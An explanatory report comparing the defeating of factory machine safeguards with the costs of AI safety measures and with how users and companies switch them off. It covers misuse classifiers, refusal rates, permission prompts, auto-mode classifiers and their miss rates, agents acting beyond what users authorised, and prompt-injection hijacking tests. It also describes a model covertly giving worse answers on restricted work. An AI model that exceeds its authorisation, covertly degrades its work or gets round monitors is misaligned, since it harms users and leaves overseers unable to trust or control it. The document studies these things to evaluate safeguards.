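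Company size could also explain part of the gap. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, 59.1% of respondents said that a manager had known that safeguards were being defeated, compared with 45% in large firms. Small firms also had a larger share of affected machines (37.1% against 23.1%). They may have older equipment or less money to replace it, and a manager with an unsuitable machine may tolerate defeating because the work can't otherwise get done. But small firms supplied only 14% of the answers, so size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

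More than a fifth of machines had a disabled safeguard even in companies where superiors reportedly did not accept the practice.

### When the safeguard is at fault

Engineers who design safeguards often blame the design for what has so far looked like workers and managers trading safety for speed. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, describes machines with inspection windows too small to see through properly, machines that can't reach their intended pace with the safeguards working, and machines with tasks that can't be done without defeating a safeguard. According to the guide, defeating is inevitable if a machine has no suitable mode for setting up, and the manufacturer is responsible.

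Tomei, a safety engineer, was twice called in to review machines that their protective devices had made unusable. The CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a machine meets European requirements, does not guarantee a workable design either. Half of the defeated machines in the 2006 study carried it.

Someone who has to set up such a machine can refuse to do the job, wait for a better machine or defeat the safeguard. Defeating it for a short time, at low speed and with other precautions, can be a reasonable response. Rasmussen makes a similar point about written rules, which can't cover every situation. Civil servants who want to disrupt their own offices do it by following the rules to the letter. Operators who break formal rules may be acting rationally, given their workload and the time they have.

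When workers disable a safeguard because they can't do the job with it on, they show that the safeguard doesn't fit the work. Factory records of such cases are poor evidence that the same workers would give up a well-designed safeguard to save half a minute.

But bad design doesn't explain every case. Some operators in the HSE study left guards open so that they could smooth one part of a workpiece while the machine was still cutting another, when they could have waited. A good reason to defeat a safeguard during setting up also doesn't justify leaving it defeated when production resumes, as people often did in the German cases. The 2020–2022 survey had no question about whether the task would have been possible with the safeguard working, so it can't show how many people had to defeat the safeguard and how many did so for convenience.

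The distinction is not always sharp in practice. A scratched window makes a job slower before it makes it impossible, and workers who would otherwise accept the delay may be unable to if they have a production target to meet. A manager who sets the target without replacing the window has helped create the incentive to disable the interlock, even if someone else disables it.

### When removal is likely

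None of these explanations is specific to machines with moving parts. The factory evidence suggests that the removal of any safeguard becomes more likely the more of these conditions hold:

- The safeguard interrupts work that people do often, or prevents work that they have to do, and they have no approved alternative.
- The people who can remove it, or order its removal, keep the time or money saved.
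- Removing it takes little effort, and nobody has the job of checking that it is back in place.
- Harm is so rare that people can work without the safeguard for years and see none, or the harm falls on someone other than the person who decides.
- Deadlines or competitors create steady pressure for speed, and those in charge accept removal as a way to meet it.

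## What do AI safety measures cost?

The argument from machines covers only safety measures that require developers or users to give something up. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever people give up by insisting on an aligned AI system, meaning one that tries to do what people want. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

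Researchers worried early on that a high tax would put developers off. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, says that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with this, which were to get developers to accept the tax or to find methods that lower it.

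Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that lost performance could be measured by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one to match an unaligned model that produces one, its tax is 100%. Leike guessed that in a competitive market even 10% might be prohibitive, because business customers can easily switch to another company's model. One of Leike's examples is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious restrictions interfered with some legitimate uses. Rivals with fewer restrictions became more popular, though they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

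Different people notice different drawbacks of AI safety measures. The developer pays for extra computing. Delays hold up the developer's next product, or a user's task when an agent stops to ask permission. When a model refuses legitimate work, the person who asked for it knows at once. If a safety measure makes a model less capable, this affects everyone who uses it, but they may never find out because they have no stronger version to compare it with.

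### Filters against misuse

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. In the company's tests, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model into answering from 86% to 4.4%.

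In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues found that this version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the extra computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

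The replacement relies mostly on a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity the model already produces while writing an answer. A conversation goes to a separate classifier only if its probe score exceeds a threshold.

In an intermediate design, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one that used three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per conversation, that design used an average of 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, the same eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

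Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would probably be higher for a model that uses less computing, since the separate classifier needs the same amount whichever model it protects. The new system is also harder to beat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, about a quarter of the rate for the older design.

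The fall in refusals is less certain. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. The two figures for the older design come from different traffic and settings.

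Refusals also fall unevenly across users, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. Suppose that 1% of queries concern biology or chemistry and that all the refusals are among them. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% then means that 5% of those queries are refused. A virologist may run into the filter every week and have good reason to want it removed, even if a programmer never encounters it.

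### Safety training

Unlike filters, safety training changes the model itself and can make it worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Huang and colleagues mainly studied s1.1-32B, an openly available model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary language model to reason. Huang's team trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safer responses, going through the set five times. They tried two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, which used a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed immediately by a refusal, and SafeChain, which used long reasoning. They then tested the model on mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

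| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these problems than before it was taught to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Two other reasoning models lost about 15 points on the science test after DirectRefusal. One of them, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain and became no safer.

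These large losses are a poor guide to what a commercial developer would lose, because Huang and colleagues deliberately simplified the process and used only harmful questions in the safety training. Developers can mix in other material, which removed most of the loss when OpenAI did it with InstructGPT.

The training method also matters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the DirectRefusal examples but restricted how far the training could change the model. Ordinary training can alter every weight, the numbers that determine what a model does. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each table of weights W and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, B and A:

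W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reasoned that a model needs only a change in a few directions to refuse harmful requests, and that a change in more directions disturbs its reasoning for no benefit. A rank of 1 was enough. The method made models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters (weights) about as safe as full training did, and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The largest model became slightly worse at programming, while the smallest improved across the tests.

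Much of the loss that Huang and colleagues found therefore seems to come from how they trained the model. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against deliberate attempts to trick them, and scores on harmful questions and reasoning problems don't measure whether a model also refuses more harmless requests.

Researchers were still trying to remove the safety tax in 2026. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model generate its own safety examples and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026), from November, proposes rewarding a model for responses that can be checked automatically. It defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so a model that reasons as well as before has no safety tax, even if it turns away more legitimate users.

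Training on human preferences can even make a model more useful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that this training made small models worse at many tasks, but improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on some tests. It also made models already trained on code better at programming. Leike notes that people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The original model was hard to use because nobody had trained it to help.

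A developer who removed this training would lose customers, so the argument from machines gives no reason to expect developers to remove it. However, the gain comes mainly from the model following instructions. The Anthropic researchers found a tension between being helpful and being harmless, and refusing dangerous requests can still make a model less helpful in those cases, even if the model is better overall.

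Nobody knows whether the tax falls further in much larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) describes the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as B(N) = aN^α, where N is model size and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale, an independent researcher, measured α on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed. A model ten times larger would need slightly less training to correct false answers and about three times as much to correct the attitudes. The result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was inconclusive, and Canale makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

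### Monitoring and delay

AI agents can do damage through their actions as well as their answers, so developers use other models to check what agents have done. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that OpenAI built with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The system reviews the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. Reviewing sessions afterward doesn't slow the agents down, but it can't stop a harmful action during the session.

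OpenAI later extended monitoring to customers, and states in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors all of the model's tool use in external deployment, "with significant compute cost". That description is hard to compare with the percentages for misuse filters. The cost depends mostly on how much of the traffic an expensive monitor has to read. For example, if reading a session costs a quarter as much as running the agent (an invented figure), checking every session adds 25% to the cost of running the agent, while checking only the tenth that a cheap screen picks out adds 2.5%, plus the cost of the screen.

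Anthropic made this kind of saving with its classifiers, but those classifiers look for only a few kinds of weapons content. Agents can misbehave in many more ways, so a cheap screen might miss more. Customers are also unlikely to notice if a developer monitors less, because a monitor that reads sessions afterwards doesn't interrupt customers or block their requests.

The delays that safety measures cause are easier to measure in time than in money. Leike recalls that aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and that the company could later produce a good model in three because it reused code and data. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also introduced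 a 14-day wait before a new model may help to develop its successor, and moved more than 100 employees from pretraining to safety and security work. How far a company falls behind during a six-week delay depends on whether its competitors wait too.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, in June 2026. When the safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answered it, and the user could see that this had happened. For requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced ones, the safeguard instead made Claude less effective without notifying the user. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a critic's essay, lists examples of these requests from the system card, Anthropic's published description of the model: pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for distributed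 training and the design of AI chips.

Hiding the safeguard made it a greater burden on honest users. If users can see that a weaker model has answered, they can check the work or use another product, but otherwise they may spend days looking for the fault in their own code.

Customers objected within days. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI systems improving themselves should stop using its own best model for frontier work and leave it available to everyone else. Anthropic at first defended the restriction, saying it avoided speeding up those most willing to break the company's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. From that week, flagged requests would visibly go to the older Opus 4.8, and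 developers whose own software sent such a request would receive a reason, according to a further Fortune (2026) report.

Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Public pressure led Anthropic to stop concealing the restriction, but the company kept the restriction itself. This is weaker evidence that companies keep burdensome measures than it may seem, because the people most burdened by this one are building AI models, and some of them compete with Anthropic. A company has less reason to remove a safeguard that also holds back its rivals.

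Anthropic kept the restriction in Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. According to its system card, the model visibly switches to the older Opus 5 for a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development, and the safeguards will not covertly alter answers. Anthropic promises on its support page that users will see a notice whenever the model switches.

Over Thanksgiving in November, some users complained that Claude was again interfering with harmless AI development work without telling them. Wright reports that it is unclear whether what they saw is connected to the documented safeguards, and that Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. Nobody has established that Anthropic broke its promise.

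Poor work on a difficult task looks much the same whether a hidden safeguard or an ordinary mistake caused it. Telling them apart would require running matched tasks many times, some on frontier model development and others equally hard but unrelated, and checking whether Claude does unusually badly on the restricted subject without showing a notice. A few bad sessions reported on social media are not enough evidence. But since June, customers have had a reason to suspect sabotage when they might otherwise have suspected a bug, and that loss of trust is another drawback of the original safeguard.

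### Who pays and who can remove

Users burdened by a developer's safeguard can often only complain or switch to another company. Developers bear most of the burden of monitoring and delay themselves, and they also decide whether to continue these measures.

| Measure | Cost | Who bears it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2026 version | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of queries flagged | Developer pays for computing; users lose refused work | Developer |
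| Safety training of reasoning models | From 31 points of accuracy to a slight gain, depending on the method and model | Everyone who uses the model | Developer, or anyone able to retrain a published model |
| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | "Significant" computing | Developer | Developer |
| Anthropic's limits on frontier AI development | A weaker model for flagged requests, some of them harmless | AI researchers, including competitors | Developer |
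| Postponed training | At least six weeks at Anthropic in 2026 | Developer, and customers waiting for the model | Developer |
| Gemini's adjustable content filters | Some harmless content blocked | Deployer and its users | Deployer |
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | Interruptions | User | User, unless the deployer's administrators prevent it |

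## Do people who use AI agents switch the safeguards off?

Programmers who work with AI agents are the AI users most like machine operators, because they have to put up with the permission prompts and can usually turn them off. Developers of coding agents can also record what their users do, so some of the evidence here comes from counts, whereas the German factory surveys relied on experts' estimates.

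### How an agent asks for permission

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, its coding agent Claude Code can read a project's files without asking. For most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) or reach the network, it first shows the user the action and waits for an answer. Anthropic says a developer may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

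Anthropic's documentation describes several ways to reduce the number of permission prompts. Users can write an allow rule, which approves a type of command in advance. The rule might cover only the command that runs the project's tests, or it might cover every Python program, which would let the agent do almost anything on the computer. Users can also let the agent edit files without asking while it still asks about other actions.

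The most drastic option is bypass mode, which drops nearly all permission prompts and safety checks. The first time someone uses it, a warning asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Once they accept, the warning normally doesn't appear again. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's own system.

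Claude Code users can also review a whole task at once. In plan mode, the agent studies the problem and proposes a plan, which the user approves or sends back.

### What users do

Anthropic published usage figures for Claude Code in August 2026, some of them from June.

| Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts |
| 39% rejected | Plans |
| 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands | Active users of the command-line version |
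| 62% had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | Users |
| 25% began in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |

In March, Anthropic had reported that users approved 93% of prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if one in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. The rejected plans show that users will push back when Claude Code prompts them, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different solution.

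Anthropic reports that 5% had allow rules covering any shell command and another 43% had rules covering any program in a language such as Python, which it considers practically the same. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone with an allow rule had one that lets nearly everything through. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A programmer who is tired of approving one harmless script may write a rule that approves every later script as well, much as a machinist who disables a door switch for one job may leave it disabled for the next.

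The 62% includes both users who once silenced the prompts for a harmless command and users who work in bypass mode every day. The 25% is the best measure of how often people switch the prompts off altogether, but some of those sessions probably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, where the prompts would have added little protection.

Experienced users of Claude Code give the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each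 step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

Interrupting an agent works only if the user is watching and the damage is slow enough to stop. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users adjusting the product to suit them as they got to know it. People who disliked the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

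The same study covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People had some form of oversight over 87% of the agents' actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

OpenAI saw similar behaviour among users of its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with restricted access, and asks for approval when it needs to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these requests frustrate users, who switch to a mode with no such limits or write overly permissive rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". These users had access to OpenAI's own systems and to colleagues who study the risks, so they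 are unlikely to have done this out of ignorance.

Users don't always choose freely to change these settings. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a customer of Cursor, another maker of coding software, complained that approving a single command could change the approval setting for all later ones, because a box in the prompt was already ticked. Cursor conceded that this did not make consent clear enough. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands now include an option that both approves the command and switches to auto mode, Anthropic's automatic alternative, so users are offered a way to avoid the prompts when the prompts are most annoying.

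### Why these are not factory percentages

It is a coincidence that the share of sessions that began in bypass mode (25%) is close to the share of machines on which German experts believed that safeguards were defeated (27.2%). The first figure counts sessions, so a programmer who starts twenty a day counts twenty times as much as one who starts a single session, whereas the second averages estimates for machines and includes safeguards that people defeat only for certain tasks. The 62% is even less comparable to any factory figure, because it covers a user's whole history. If 62% of a factory's workers had once opened a guard, every guard could still be in place today.

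Writing an allow rule also differs from defeating an interlock, which goes against the designer's intentions. A programmer who writes an allow rule is using a feature that Anthropic built, sometimes in the way Anthropic recommends. Counting all such rules as defeated safeguards would overstate the problem.

Counting only changed settings would understate how much protection is lost, because a user who approves everything without reading it still appears in the usage records to have a working safeguard. Measuring the loss from unread approvals requires an experiment.

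### The test with 1,053 people

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode's classifier caught 89%. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. The dangerous command appeared partway through each session, and approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

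The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, the testers would have added six refusals to the classifier's 937, raising the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. About one in ten would still have got past both. Asking people who review like this to check the classifier's work would therefore add almost no protection.

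Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so unless the command appeared at random times, some of the drop may be because the longer sessions had more of these people.

But fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, since even the early testers missed 83% of the commands. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs.

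Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is wide enough to allow for considerable error. If programmers at their own desks caught dangerous commands five times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only 68%, compared with the classifier's 89%. The 89% is less reliable than it looks, though, because "clearly dangerous" commands are the easiest kind for the classifier to recognise.

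### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a series of checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A matching rule usually settles the matter, but auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to let almost any command run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from some protected ones. Anthropic's reason is that programmers can review such edits afterwards with version control, which keeps a history of changes.
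3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the action before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

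The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it.

In March, Anthropic published error rates for this design. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the fast stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would have brought back much of the interruption. Adding the slower stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

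The 17% comes from only 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

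Outside researchers tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs when some nearby jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because the agent often made changes by editing files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

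Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues built tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets look alike. Their result measures how auto mode performs on hard cases, which are less common in ordinary work.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 jobs in November on newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (an agent from the Chinese developer Qwen), and 78 of 84 in Codex. With a stronger model as the checker, Claude Code approved only one of 24, but only because that model refused to give a verdict on difficult cases, which the product treats as a block. The stronger checker also blocked far more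 legitimate work in a separate set of tasks.

Most of the errors came from limits that users hadn't stated. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be deleted. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of these actions instead of between 67% and 92%, and they blocked legitimate work less often. When the agents redid the complete jobs with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

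A human reviewer could do better than the classifier here, since a user who reads "delete these four files" may know that two of them belong to a colleague. Neither team had people review the same actions, so it's unclear how often users would notice. But a prompt at least lets the user check the action before it runs, whereas auto mode requires them to think of the rule beforehand.

### Redesign or removal?

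Anthropic's case for auto mode closely resembles the German insurers' advice to machine builders to remove the incentive to defeat a safeguard. At launch, *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the old default as "purposefully conservative" and the new mode as a middle path between asking for constant approval and asking for none. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tiring of permission prompts and moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. Trębacz and colleagues give the same reason for the similar mode in Codex. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox, and without the automatic reviewer each would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, so three reached the user.

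Some evidence from real work suggests that the redesign makes people safer. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves. If people follow that advice, the riskiest work goes to manual sessions, which would then show more harm even if both modes were equally safe.

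One could also describe the same change as removing human approval because it was slow. Anthropic advertises that teams using auto mode produce more, and that the mode makes it practical to leave its newer models running for hours. Anthropic sells the use of its models, so it gains from both. When it launched auto mode in March, it recommended using it in isolated environments. By August it was making auto mode the default on several plans, and its November documentation lists it as the starting mode on every plan. Five months of testing and improvement could justify making it the default, but commercial pressure would favor the same decision.

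Anthropic set out to establish whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That comparison makes sense if the aim is to reduce accidents now, but its baseline is a safeguard already weakened by inattention. The less carefully people review prompts, the easier the standard is to meet. Comparing auto mode with fewer and better prompts would be a harder test. The users who rejected 39% of plans were clearly reading at least some of them, and a prompt that appeared ten times a week might get more attention than one that appears a hundred times a day.

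The change also affects some of the wrong people. Users who had saved bypass mode as their default keep it, although on several plans Claude Code shows them a one-time offer to switch. Careful users who had relied on the old default move to auto mode after a single notice. They can switch back, but they need to know what they lose by staying in auto mode.

Whether auto mode makes users safer overall depends on how many approve prompts without reading them and how many review them carefully. Anthropic's data suggest that the first group is much larger but don't show its size. Anthropic's June figures also provide a baseline for testing its claim about incentives. If people bypassed the prompts because they were tired of them, the share of sessions that begin in bypass mode should now fall well below 25%. If the share stays near 25%, many users wanted no checks, even less intrusive ones.

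### "It worked last time"

Security researcher Johann Rehberger sees a more general danger in trusting AI systems to act unsupervised. In an essay that Willison quoted in December 2025, Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to companies that treat a model's output as reliable when it is not. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or skip human oversight. They then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

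People can quickly lose the habit of approving an agent's actions. When auto mode had been available for only a few months, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said in a conversation with Willison, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow". Forgetting the prompts is harmless if auto mode works, but a team that had drifted into danger would forget them just as easily. People's comfort with the new arrangement therefore doesn't show whether Rehberger is right.

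Addressing the warning takes evidence from deliberate attempts to make the safeguard fail, and Anthropic has gathered some. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work and reported those that got through. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions, making 720 attempts on each of three Claude models. None succeeded in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems.

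Willison, who had predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agent security in 2026, accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he still wants more independent confirmation. Trębacz and colleagues are similarly cautious about Codex. Testers had misled its reviewer into approving commands.

A factory can check an interlock by opening the gate and seeing whether the machine stops. Companies that use agents could similarly plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in ordinary sessions, at random and without notice, and count how many get through. Unlike the tester experiment, this would measure people doing their own work. It would answer Rehberger only if the company also decided beforehand what miss rate would make it bring the prompts back. Anthropic could bring them back by turning auto mode off from its own servers, since sessions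 that would have used it then start in Manual mode.

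## Have companies run AI systems with safeguards removed?

A company that develops an AI system can remove protections that its users cannot access. The case most similar to a factory machine is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system, and an operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph.

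### The Uber test car

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo had built the car with a safety system that could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, warned the driver of an imminent collision, and braked if the driver did nothing. The system stayed on when a person drove but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, which Volvo had made possible. Both companies told investigators that Volvo's system and Uber's were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

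Uber's own software reacted late. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it did, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them there.

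The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to give the software time to check whether the danger was real or the operator time to take over. The car travelled about 60 feet during that second, and the operator got no signal that the wait had begun. By the end of the wait, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash. In that situation the software was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

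Uber told NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. Its first explanation was similar, that it wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of NTSB's early findings.

That left only the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person.

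| Protection | What Uber did | Uber's reason | When road tests resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Turned it off while Uber's software drove | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | On at all times, after Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system takes priority |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed it by a second, and left it out when it could only soften a crash | False alarms | No delay, and hard braking even if it only softens a crash |
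| Second operator | Cut the crew to one | More test cars on the road; a new tablet made recording easier | Two people in each car, with a camera that checks the driver's attention |

The Volvo system would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its speed. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, replicated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard car also missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

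Uber's wish to develop faster best explains why it removed the second operator, because the company said the change let it run more test cars. The tablet made recording simpler, but a lone operator had to look away from the road to use it and had no colleague to object if they used a phone.

The Volvo system is a less clear case. The interference was a real problem, but Uber and Volvo solved it within nine months, while Uber's cars were off public roads. Uber could presumably have solved it before testing at 45 mph if it had been willing to start later. The NTSB doesn't report that anyone at Uber weighed this choice, so it is only an inference that Uber preferred to start sooner.

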